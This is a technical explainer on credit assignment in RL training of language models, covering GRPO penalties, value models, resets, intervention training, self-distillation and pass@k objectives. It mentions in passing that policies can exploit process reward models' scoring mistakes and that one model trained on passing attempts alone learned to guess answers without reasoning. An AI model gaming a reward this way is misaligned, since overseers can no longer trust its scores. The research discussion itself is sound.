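Correct steps are common in failed attempts. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 competition problems and had another language model judge each step without knowing whether the answer passed. The judge rated 51.5% of the steps in failed answers as correct, and 6.6% of the steps in passing answers, which GRPO rewarded, as wrong. It checked only whether each step was locally correct, so the 51.5% may include valid algebra that builds on an earlier mistake.

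### When the blame averages out

A penalty on a sound step does no lasting harm if the step earns enough reward in passing attempts. Suppose n attempts in a group contain the step. Their advantages add up to

total push = n × (pass rate of those n attempts − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO therefore reinforces a step if the attempts that contain it pass more often than the group as a whole. If both passing attempts and three of the six failing ones start with the same correct step, that step receives rewards of 2 × 1.73 and penalties of 3 × 0.58, for a net push of about +1.7. If all eight attempts start with it, the net push is zero. A mistake that occurs only in failed attempts is penalised with no reward to offset it.

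Rewards and penalties from different attempts add exactly only where the attempts share the same text up to that point. After the attempts diverge, a reward in one offsets a penalty in another only to the extent that the model's shared parameters process the two passages similarly.

An update can also discourage the better approach by chance. Suppose one approach passes 20% of the time and the alternatives pass 10% of the time. If two attempts in a group use the better approach, both fail 64% of the time. When both fail and any other attempt passes, the update makes the better approach less likely. These errors even out over many groups, but a rarely used approach may become too rare to sample before that happens.

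Long attempts make the problem worse. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and any mistake makes the attempt fail, a ten-step attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and getting the first step right raises that to 63%. With fifty steps the figures are 7.7% and 8.1%, so the outcome is much weaker evidence of whether the first step was right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, concludes that giving every token the same advantage works tolerably for short attempts but becomes less and less informative for agents, which act over many turns. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

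Training only on failed attempts removes the rewards from successful attempts that would otherwise offset the penalty on correct steps. *TTPO* (2026), which applies GRPO's update only to failures, limits the harm to those steps by penalizing half of the tokens in each failed attempt and leaving most of the likely ones unpenalized.

### Where the lost probability goes

When a penalty makes one token less likely, the others gain, but not equally. Suppose the model is about to write "factor", "expand" or "substitute", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A policy-gradient step of size 1 with an advantage of −1 lowers the penalized token's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability. The result depends on which token the model had sampled:

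| | Factor | Expand | Substitute | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| After penalizing "factor" | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| After penalizing "substitute" | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

Penalizing "factor" moves about 95% of the lost probability to "expand", the likeliest alternative. This helps if expanding is the right move. If substituting is right, the model has to try expanding and fail before "substitute" gains much probability, and even then, penalizing "expand" raises "substitute" only to 0.13. A much smaller step would have increased entropy, but this one is large enough to make "expand" the most likely move.

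Penalizing "substitute" concentrates probability on choices the model already preferred, which is the kind of change the lower clipping limit restrains. If substituting was sound and the mistake came later, the penalty has removed most of the probability of a good alternative.

Under the same rule, a penalty on a failed attempt lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01, so routine grammar and algebra hardly change. The penalty mostly affects tokens for which the model had plausible alternatives, including those it chose well.

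### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of reward and penalty by training one copy of a model only on its passing attempts and another only on its failing ones. They used 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

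| | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Passing attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failing attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, rewards weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

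On MATH, training only on failed attempts produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and kept pass@256 at its starting level. Training only on successful attempts also raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results at 256 attempts show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the redistribution described above. Qwen's mathematics models already give sensible alternatives a fair probability, so suppressing a wrong choice often promotes a right one. They conclude that penalties refine the model's existing knowledge and do not add new behaviour. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, support this. Training on failures alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with reasoning on, whereas training on passes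 alone brought no improvement.

Besides separating passes from failures, Zhu and colleagues departed from GRPO by giving each attempt a raw score of +1 or −1, without subtracting the group's average. The model trained on failures therefore also learned from groups in which every attempt failed, which GRPO ignores. The model trained on passes kept reinforcing answers to problems it already always solved, which probably added to its loss of variety.

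Later tests were less favourable. Training on failures alone had already fallen short of GRPO's accuracy in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance decline after hundreds of updates. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split on three models, with DAPO for comparison:

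- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of attempt, but less than with both. Training on failures only matched DAPO's pass@32.
- A model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on failures alone and ended up writing garbled text. On passes alone, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

The garbled text fits the token example. If penalties continue without any rewards, each one moves probability away from what the model wrote, and nothing moves it back towards coherent language. The effect on entropy has held up better. Like Jin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and *EAPO* (2026), which used open-ended questions, all report lower entropy after training on passes alone than on failures alone.

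### Correct answers that lose probability

Penalties can also keep correct attempts in the same group from becoming more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight attempts per problem from three small models and kept the problems with both passing and failing attempts. For each problem, they restored the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured how much the probability of the passing attempts changed. On some problems the probability hardly rose, and on others it fell. Without the penalties, it often rose several times as much.

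The smallest gains came on problems where failed attempts were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One problem asks how many odd primes are below 30. A failed attempt listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalty fell on words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which the correct solution also needs. Deng, Ren and colleagues show that penalizing a word does more damage when the model's internal state at that word resembles its state while writing a correct answer.

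A small rise is not necessarily a fault, because if a right and a wrong answer differ only in the last step, only that step needs to change. The penalties also helped overall. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five sets of mathematics problems under full GRPO, compared with 39.8% without the penalties.

The proposed fix, NTHR, estimates how much penalizing each token of a failed attempt would lower the probability of the group's correct attempts, and reduces the penalty where the estimate exceeds a threshold. The correct attempts then gained more probability than under plain GRPO, and more than when the researchers spared the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, on the 3-billion-parameter model, is doubtful because it came almost entirely from five more correct answers on a set of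 40 problems, while accuracy fell on two larger sets.

The penalty can make training collapse in search agents, which answer questions by querying a search engine over several rounds. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a search agent with GRPO. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. Correct attempts had been growing less likely since about step 60, even while rewards were still rising. The decline accelerated after step 120, and the model eventually produced nonsense. The decline speeds itself up because a penalty changes a token's logit more when the token is already unlikely.

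*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 44% of the intermediate steps penalized in a 7-billion-parameter search agent were probably correct. The paper counts a step as correct if every document it retrieved was also retrieved in successful attempts. Early searches were the most likely to be wrongly penalized, because more steps that could fail came after them.

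Both groups stopped the collapse by protecting these steps, which is fairly good evidence that the penalties helped cause it. Deng, Li and colleagues added a term that resists any fall in the probability of an action. Wu and colleagues reduced the penalty on a search, with a larger reduction when passing attempts had found more of the same documents. They also increased the reward for correct final answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method averaged 56.7 across seven sets of questions, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the reference answer. Deng, Li and colleagues' method averaged 54.7, and standard GRPO, which collapsed at step 58 of 205, averaged 49.2.

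### Varied and repeated mistakes

A group's wrong answers also contain information that a pass-or-fail score discards. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts from Qwen3-8B at each problem in six sets of competition problems, before and after training the model with DAPO. They measured error diversity as the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the number of wrong attempts. Among the quarter of problems with the most varied errors, about 80% had a higher pass rate after training. The share was lower among problems with more similar errors.

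Identical wrong answers usually came from the same faulty reasoning. Liu and colleagues had another language model compare pairs of failed attempts at 127 problems. On 94% of the problems, two attempts with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic error than two with different wrong answers. One problem asks for the sum of the radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. All 32 attempts set up the same distance function and found the values that lead to the two radii, 9 and 41, whose sum, 50, is the correct answer. Nine attempts then kept only the radius of 9, four kept only the radius of 41, and six allowed a negative radius that cancelled the positive one and gave 0.

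The link between varied errors and improvement is weaker evidence about learning than it appears. A problem with only one wrong attempt automatically gets the highest diversity score, so the score partly reflects how easy the problem was, although this cannot explain why the trend also held among problems with no passes. But the model never trained on these test problems, so it cannot have learned from its wrong answers to them. Varied answers may simply indicate that the model has not settled on one answer and is already close to producing the correct one.

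Liu and colleagues' training method, EDAS, increases the penalty on common wrong answers and reduces it on rare ones. Suppose six of eight attempts fail, four with the same answer and two with different ones. Without EDAS, each failed attempt gets −0.58. With EDAS, the four get −0.64 each and the other two get −0.46 each. If all six give the same answer, each gets −0.69.

Qwen3-8B averaged 54.1% accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems when trained with EDAS and 47.8% with DAPO. Qwen3-4B averaged 53.7% with EDAS and 51.8% with DAPO. The larger model did worse than the smaller one under DAPO, so part of its 6-point gain may reflect a poor baseline run. Of 64 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 32 times each before training, it solved 30 at least once with EDAS and 22 with DAPO.

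### How much weight failures should get

The most successful settings use both rewards and penalties but give penalties more weight. Zhu and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when rewards had half the weight of penalties. They also tested Zhu and colleagues' weighting on all three of their models, and it beat DAPO by about one point on average.

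Choosing which tokens to emphasize helped more. Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, increases the penalty on likely tokens in failed attempts and the reward for unlikely tokens in successful ones, then phases out both increases during training. It beat DAPO by 3 to 5 points. Keeping the extra weights for too long made training collapse.

Penalising failed attempts helps exploration most when the model strongly favours a wrong choice, gives a sensible alternative a reasonable probability, and succeeds often enough to protect the steps that right and wrong answers share. It harms exploration when the penalty falls on a rare but sound idea, or when successes are too few to restore the probability that penalties remove. Even a well-placed penalty barely raises the probability of a very unlikely solution, because almost all of the freed probability goes to more likely alternatives.

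## Finding the step where a failed attempt went wrong

Penalizing only the step that caused the failure would do less damage to sound reasoning. Finding that step requires measuring how much each step helped or hurt. The standard measure is easy to define, but estimating it takes a lot of compute.

### The value of a partial attempt

The value of a partial attempt is the probability that it will pass if the current policy completes it. A step's credit is the value just after the step minus the value just before it. Suppose a model passes a problem half the time, and one of its failed attempts goes like this:

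| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Chooses to factor it | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Solves the resulting equation correctly | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| States the wrong answer | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

Most of the fall in value occurs at the step where the model drops the minus sign. The value falls to 0.1 there rather than to zero because the model sometimes corrects such an error.

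The credits add up to −0.50, which is the final result (0) minus the value at the start (0.50). The intermediate values always cancel, so the credits divide this total among the steps. If half the group passed, GRPO without division by the standard deviation would assign the full −0.50 to every step, including the two that helped.

A step's credit can differ from its correctness because value depends on what the policy can do. A valid first step towards a proof that the model cannot finish has a low value. A mistake that the model nearly always corrects lowers the value only slightly. If the value is already close to zero, even a serious error gets almost no blame, because the value can barely fall further.

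### Value models, sampled continuations and process reward models

PPO's value model estimates the value at every token in a single pass over the attempt, so it takes little compute to use once trained, but it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token. If it does not detect the missing minus sign, its estimate stays near 0.6 until the wrong answer appears, and PPO attributes the failure to the last step.

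The alternative is to measure the value directly. A program cuts the attempt off after a given step, has the policy finish it several times, and counts how many completions pass. VinePPO, an early method of this kind for language models, kept PPO's update but replaced the value model with sampled continuations. Zhang classifies the approach as Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over random samples.

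Such estimates are right on average, but precise ones require many continuations. With 16 continuations on each side of the error, a fall in the success rate from 0.6 to 0.1 is clear, at about 3.5 standard errors. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would need about 200 continuations on each side to reach two standard errors. In an attempt with 50 steps, even 16 continuations after each step would take about as much text as 400 complete attempts.

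A process reward model learns to score steps from a large labelled collection, so the labelling work is reused across later attempts. The labels come from people who judge each step or from sampled continuations. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses. One series of these models from Qwen needed about three million attempts and elaborate filtering. Existing models do poorly on difficult problems, and policies can learn to exploit their scoring mistakes. Researchers have not settled what the score should measure, and a low score for a bad step does not supply a better step. Yang and colleagues found no good process reward model for the Qwen3 models they were training and ran no comparison, so these weaknesses are reasons for avoiding process reward models rather than experimental results against them.

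### Resets to an earlier step

In a reset, a program cuts a failed attempt at some step, and the policy writes a group of continuations from there. GRPO compares these continuations with one another and trains the policy only on the tokens after the cut, so the earlier steps are neither rewarded nor penalized. Because the continuations share those earlier steps, any difference in outcome comes from what follows the cut.

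*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing where to cut a failed attempt. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its own failed attempt as a numbered list of steps and asks it to identify the first wrong one. Neither method needs a reference solution, only the verifier's check of the answer. For each problem, the policy makes four fresh attempts and four continuations from one cut. Using all eight for continuations did worse on most of the tests.

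They also prove how much a perfect choice of cut would help in an idealized version of the method. A point is improvable if some next step would raise the value by at least a set amount. If 10% of the points that a policy reaches are improvable, resetting only to those takes one hundredth as many sampled continuations as resetting at random, and the guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large. The theorem covers a single update and assumes a perfect test for improvable points.

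The benefits were less clear in practice. Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. SRPO scored best on seven of the ten sets with Qwen and on six with Olmo, but the largest gains came on subjects far from the training material. On physics questions, Qwen scored 26.6% before training, 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO. On olympiad problems like those in its training set, it scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO.

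If better credit assignment caused the gains in science, mathematics should have improved too, so something else may explain part of those gains. The scores also varied widely between runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 11.8 points for SRPO's physics score and 16.7 points for GRPO's score on a set of common-sense questions.

The programming results are more consistent. With the Olmo model, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the model would do on new problems.

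Since random resets did not help, the choice of where to cut evidently matters. Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's choices in the programming runs with those of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of SRPO's cuts came early enough to exclude the error. In those cases, at least one of four continuations passed 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the cut came too late. Part of that difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to correct. Even after a well-placed cut, all four continuations failed 71% of the time, and with a pass-or-fail verifier the model would have learned nothing from those groups.

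### Intervention Training

Intervention Training (InT) gives the policy a better step, whereas a reset leaves the policy to find one itself. Yang and colleagues designed InT for problems that the model almost never solves. In their training set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups contained no correct attempt at the start of training. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers used as a judge, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. A hint given before the attempt starts may do little to prevent an error that late.

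The method relies on the fact that comparing a solution with a correct one is easier than finding a solution. The same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, does all the work:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. It reads its failed attempt alongside a reference solution, checks each step and picks out the first error.
3. It writes one step to replace the error. The replacements are usually under 200 tokens long, while whole attempts average nearly 7,000. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
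4. The model continues from the replacement 32 times without seeing the reference solution. The researchers keep the replacement only if at least one continuation passes.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the steps before the error, followed by the replacement, when given only the problem.
6. Ordinary GRPO training follows.

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They varied the text from which the model continued:

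| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same steps and the error | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The same steps and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same steps and a 30-billion-parameter model's replacement, also written with it | 101 | 2.87% |

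Replacing the error with a step based on the reference solution raised the average pass rate 22-fold and the number of problems solved from 29 to 80 out of 334. Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution.

The paper gives 32 attempts per problem, but the two columns cannot both come from that number, because one pass on each of 40 problems would already make the average 0.37%, more than the reported average. The figures would fit 128 attempts per problem. The 40 problems solved from scratch would then have about 42 passes in total, so nearly every one was solved exactly once.

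Yang and colleagues also report that, out of 176 problems, replacements solved 18, hints taken from the opening of the reference solution solved 11, and the two together solved 25. Comparing replacements with hints on these problems is unfair to hints, because 16 attempts with a hint had already failed on each problem.

### Why going back to just before the error did not help

Resampling from just before the error solved 31 problems, while starting from scratch solved 40. The difference could be chance, but resampling from before the error clearly didn't help much. This is surprising, because the steps before the error were supposedly correct and the model had less left to do.

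Failed attempts are not a fair sample of all attempts. Suppose that, halfway through a problem, half of a model's attempts have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Fresh attempts then pass 60% of the time. But seven out of eight failures come from the weaker half, so the average value at the midpoint of a failed attempt is only 0.375. A partial attempt can contain no mistakes and still follow an approach that the model cannot complete.

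The other reason is that the model is likely to make the same mistake again. After a reset, it samples the next step with the same probabilities as before. If it would write the necessary step once in a thousand tries, four continuations will almost never include it.

The table also shows the limits of step values. Continuing from before the error gave an average pass rate of 0.073%, and continuing from after it gave 0.071%, so by the definition of credit, the error did almost no harm. Even a perfect estimate of value would not have revealed it, because the value was close to zero both before and after the error. Comparing the attempt with a reference solution finds the error because the comparison tests correctness rather than value.

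A reset alone is therefore unlikely to produce the first success on the hardest problems. SRPO's results are compatible with this, since its models trained on the kind of problems that the Qwen model solved about a quarter of the time. At the start of training in the programming runs, continuations from failed attempts passed less often than fresh attempts. More groups of continuations became useful only as the model got better at correcting its mistakes. Samanta and colleagues' theorem does not remove the difficulty, because it concerns whether a better step exists and assumes that possible steps are tried with equal probability, whereas SRPO tries only steps that the policy is likely to write.

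### What training on the replacements achieved

Yang and colleagues first tested which parts of a corrected attempt to use for fine-tuning, on 235 problems. The model solved 202 of them after training on the steps before the error together with the replacement. Leaving out the earlier steps reduced this to 162, probably because a replacement helps little if the model no longer reaches the point where it applies. Adding the successful continuation reduced it to 111. They had expected this last drop because they thought that copying a complete solution would leave less room for later exploration.

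They then fine-tuned on replacements for 1,076 problems and ran GRPO for 400 steps. The results, with pass@8 for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist and ordinary accuracy for the rest, were:

| | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
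| GRPO with hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 28.8% |

InT with GRPO raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by nearly 14 points, while GRPO alone raised it by almost 12. The 2-point difference is less than one problem's worth, because the researchers used only 40 problems from the set. Average accuracy over the four tests was 34.9% with InT and 32.0% without it.

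On the training problems, InT more than doubled GRPO's success rate, although choosing problems on which a replacement had worked probably favoured it. It also left fewer problems without a successful attempt. InT therefore makes very hard problems usable for training, as intended, but its benefit on new problems is smaller.

Fine-tuning on complete reference solutions did not improve the model, and made it much worse on one test. The starting model was very unlikely to write those solutions, and learning them raised its entropy. A corrected attempt is almost entirely the model's own text, so fine-tuning on it changes the model much less.

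### Self-distillation from successes and failures

Self-distillation gives feedback on every token without explicitly identifying an error. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, usually a recent copy of the student, is also given privileged information, such as a correct solution, and uses it to calculate how probable each token of the attempt is. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student drops a minus sign, a teacher given the correct equation should assign a low probability to the token written in its place, so the correction applies where the error occurred.

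This costs little, because the teacher only has to read the attempt. However, the teacher can also disapprove of a step because it differs from the solution it was shown, even if the step is correct. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, examine this problem in the version where the teacher sees one of the student's own correct attempts, chosen at random. Write p₀ for the starting model, d for the solution shown to the teacher and β for the coefficient of a KL penalty. They prove that the best policy under this objective is

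q\*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp( average over d of log[ p₀(y | d) / p₀(y) ] / (1 + β) )

The logarithm measures how much more likely answer y becomes when the model is given d. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reward replaces this logarithm and is the same for all correct answers.

In the three-answer example, the correct answers A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so the teacher is shown A three times as often as B. Suppose that showing it either answer doubles that answer's probability and halves the other's. The logarithm of the change in probability then averages +0.35 for A and −0.35 for B. With β at 0, the optimal ratio of A to B is 6 to 1, whereas the optimum for reinforcement learning keeps it at 3 to 1. This narrowing is part of the objective, unlike the narrowing in GRPO, which comes from the course of training.

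Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several routes of varying length to a target. Self-distillation matched or beat GRPO when the model had one attempt, but additional attempts solved few new graphs. When the researchers changed the graphs so that fewer routes worked, the self-distilled model solved none. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again had a higher pass@1 than GRPO, but its pass@k levelled off sooner. The science results are weaker evidence because the questions are multiple-choice, and a model with more varied answers will pick the right option by luck more often. In the graph task, the researchers counted the different kinds of route directly, and self-distillation produced the fewest.

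This version also needs at least one correct attempt, so it has nothing to show the teacher when every attempt fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed attempts instead. The student reads a task and predicts what might go wrong. The teacher also predicts what might go wrong, but after seeing the student's failed attempt, the reference answer and sometimes a note on the error. Training brings the student's prediction closer to the teacher's. The model does not have to write these predictions when it is later used, so any benefit to its solutions comes through the parameters that both tasks share.

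With a 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of groups contained only failures, and ordinary RLVR ended with a success rate of 0.0%. Adding the new objective raised it to 60.6% with the same number of attempts. For Qwen3.5-4B, which had more successes to learn from, adding the objective to GRPO raised average accuracy from 46.2% to 56.3% in mathematics and from 36.9% to 45.2% in programming. The comparison with GRPO is slightly uneven because the teacher is given the reference answer, while GRPO uses only pass-or-fail results. Still, the 60.6% success rate shows that all-fail groups can be useful if training has another source of information about the task.

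### Credit in long tasks with tools

Credit assignment is even harder for agents that edit code or browse the web, because their attempts are long and attempts at the same task soon stop being comparable. After a few commands, one agent may have found the faulty file while another has broken the test suite. The group's average result measures how hard the task was from the start, but not how likely either agent is to succeed from its current position.

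Sampling continuations is also harder, because copying the conversation so far does not restore the files, web pages and running programs that the agent has changed. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang proves that if something outside the text affects the outcome, logs of actions and results may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. A fair comparison requires restoring the whole environment before trying the alternative.

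These difficulties have brought the value model back into use. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a value model for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the method Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2. The lead researchers did the work as interns at the company.

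The pieces come from context compaction. When an agent has nearly filled the amount of text it can process at once, it summarizes its work and continues from the summary and its last two turns. A poor summary can ruin the rest of the attempt. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the summaries, success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They therefore train the agent to write summaries along with its other actions, using the final result as the reward for both.

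Compaction makes group comparison harder. Attempts take very different amounts of time, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest in each group while the policy continues to change, so the finished attempts are out of date. Each piece of a compacted attempt also starts from a different summary, and a group average doesn't account for those differences. Li, Hou and colleagues avoid the waiting by sampling only one attempt per task. GRPO could not learn from a group of one, because the attempt's reward would always equal the group mean, but a value model can still provide an advantage.

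Their recipe puts considerable effort into making the value model accurate. It begins as a copy of the policy, trains for 50 steps before reinforcement learning starts, and then gets two updates for each update of the policy. The advantage of a token is the sum of the changes in value from that token onwards, and each change counts for less the later it comes, by a factor λ per token. With λ at 0.95, a result 90 tokens away would have less than 1% of its full weight. The researchers instead set

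λ = 1 − 1 / (1.5 × L)

where L is the length of the response in tokens. The final result then keeps about half of its weight even at the first token.

Splitting an attempt can also make early actions seem much closer to the outcome than they were. This happens if the calculation treats each piece separately and puts the final reward at the end of each. Multiplying the advantages in a piece by λ^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces, approximately corrects this. An exact calculation would also pass later changes in value back to earlier pieces, but then the computer could not process the pieces in parallel.

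After this training, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, scored 66.4% on a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up 6.6 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, its score rose 4.9 points to 26.2%. Both versions used compaction during the tests, so the gains come from training, but this comparison does not isolate the value model's contribution.

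The same is true of GLM-5.2 itself. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2*, reports that the model scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.5% for GLM-5.1, and 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, up from 58.4%. The model had also changed in other ways. For example, it could process five times as much text as the earlier GLM-5. Developers have not agreed on a single method, and DeepSeek still used GRPO that year for the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4. Z.ai's choice shows that a value model is practical at 750 billion parameters, and that for very long tasks it can be more convenient than the group comparison that was meant to replace it.

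## Training objectives that reward variety

Better credit assignment improves training, but the objective is still to maximize the chance that a single attempt passes. If one way of solving a problem already works, learning a second does not raise that chance. Several methods therefore change the objective, and pass@k is the obvious choice.

### Pass@k as an objective

On a problem with pass rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating with respect to p gives k(1 − p)^(k−1), so

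gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of pass@1

On a single problem, the two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size. GRPO also rescales the pass@1 gradient, because dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies it by about 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large.

The pass@1 gradient is itself small on very hard and very easy problems, roughly in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the weight gives the total push that a problem's correct answers receive:

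| Pass rate | Weight, pass@8 | Weight, GRPO | Push, pass@1 | Push, pass@8 | Push, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 3.3 | 0.09 | almost 0 | 0.30 |

GRPO makes its largest updates on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Training on pass@8 concentrates on problems that the model solves around 10% of the time and almost ignores those it solves half the time. The main effect of training on pass@8 is to change how much each problem contributes to the updates.

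Pass@k does not depend on which correct answers a model gives. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives answer A 40% of the time and never gives B has the same pass@8 as one that splits the 40% between A and B. Exact training on pass@8 would also take the policy along the same path as training on pass@1, at a different speed, so A's lead over B would be the same at any given pass rate. Training on pass@8 preserves variety only because it nearly stops at a moderate pass rate, before most of the narrowing occurs.

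Training only on pass@k can leave a model much less accurate than ordinary training would. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training on pass@k with a KL penalty is equivalent to ordinary training with a separate penalty strength for each problem. For a problem that the starting model passes 40% of the time, with k at 8 and a KL coefficient of 0.04, the best policy under pass@k training passes 56% of the time. Ordinary training would give the same result with a coefficient of about 1.6, whereas with a coefficient of 0.04 it would bring the pass rate close to 100%. Raising the pass rate above 56% adds almost nothing to the pass@8 objective, because pass@8 is already 99.9% at that rate.

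A milder option is to maximize the logarithm of the pass rate, which weights each problem by the inverse of its pass rate. The weight is 10 at a pass rate of 10%, 2 at 50% and 1.1 at 90%, so training favours hard problems but still gives easier ones some weight. Apart from a constant, this logarithm equals the sum of pass@k/k over every k.

The simplest way to add pass@k to GRPO is to give every attempt in a group a reward of 1 if any of them passes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO learns no more from this shared reward than from a group in which every attempt fails.

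### Why training on pass@k can lower pass@1

The two objectives agree on any single problem, but they can conflict when the same model has to solve several problems. Suppose a model has two strategies but cannot choose between them based on the problem. One always solves the same 80% of the problems and fails on the rest, and the other solves only the remaining 20%.

| Attempts using the more successful strategy | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
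|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 96.6% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Training on pass@1 moves a model to the bottom row, and training on pass@8 moves it to the top row. A model that starts in the middle row therefore loses 15 points of pass@1 if trained on pass@8.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this result. It treats a policy as a mixture of strategies that all problems share. Once the strategies specialize in different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the starting model overtakes the trained one in pass@k at some k. The paper also derives an update that traces the best attainable combinations of pass@1 and pass@k.

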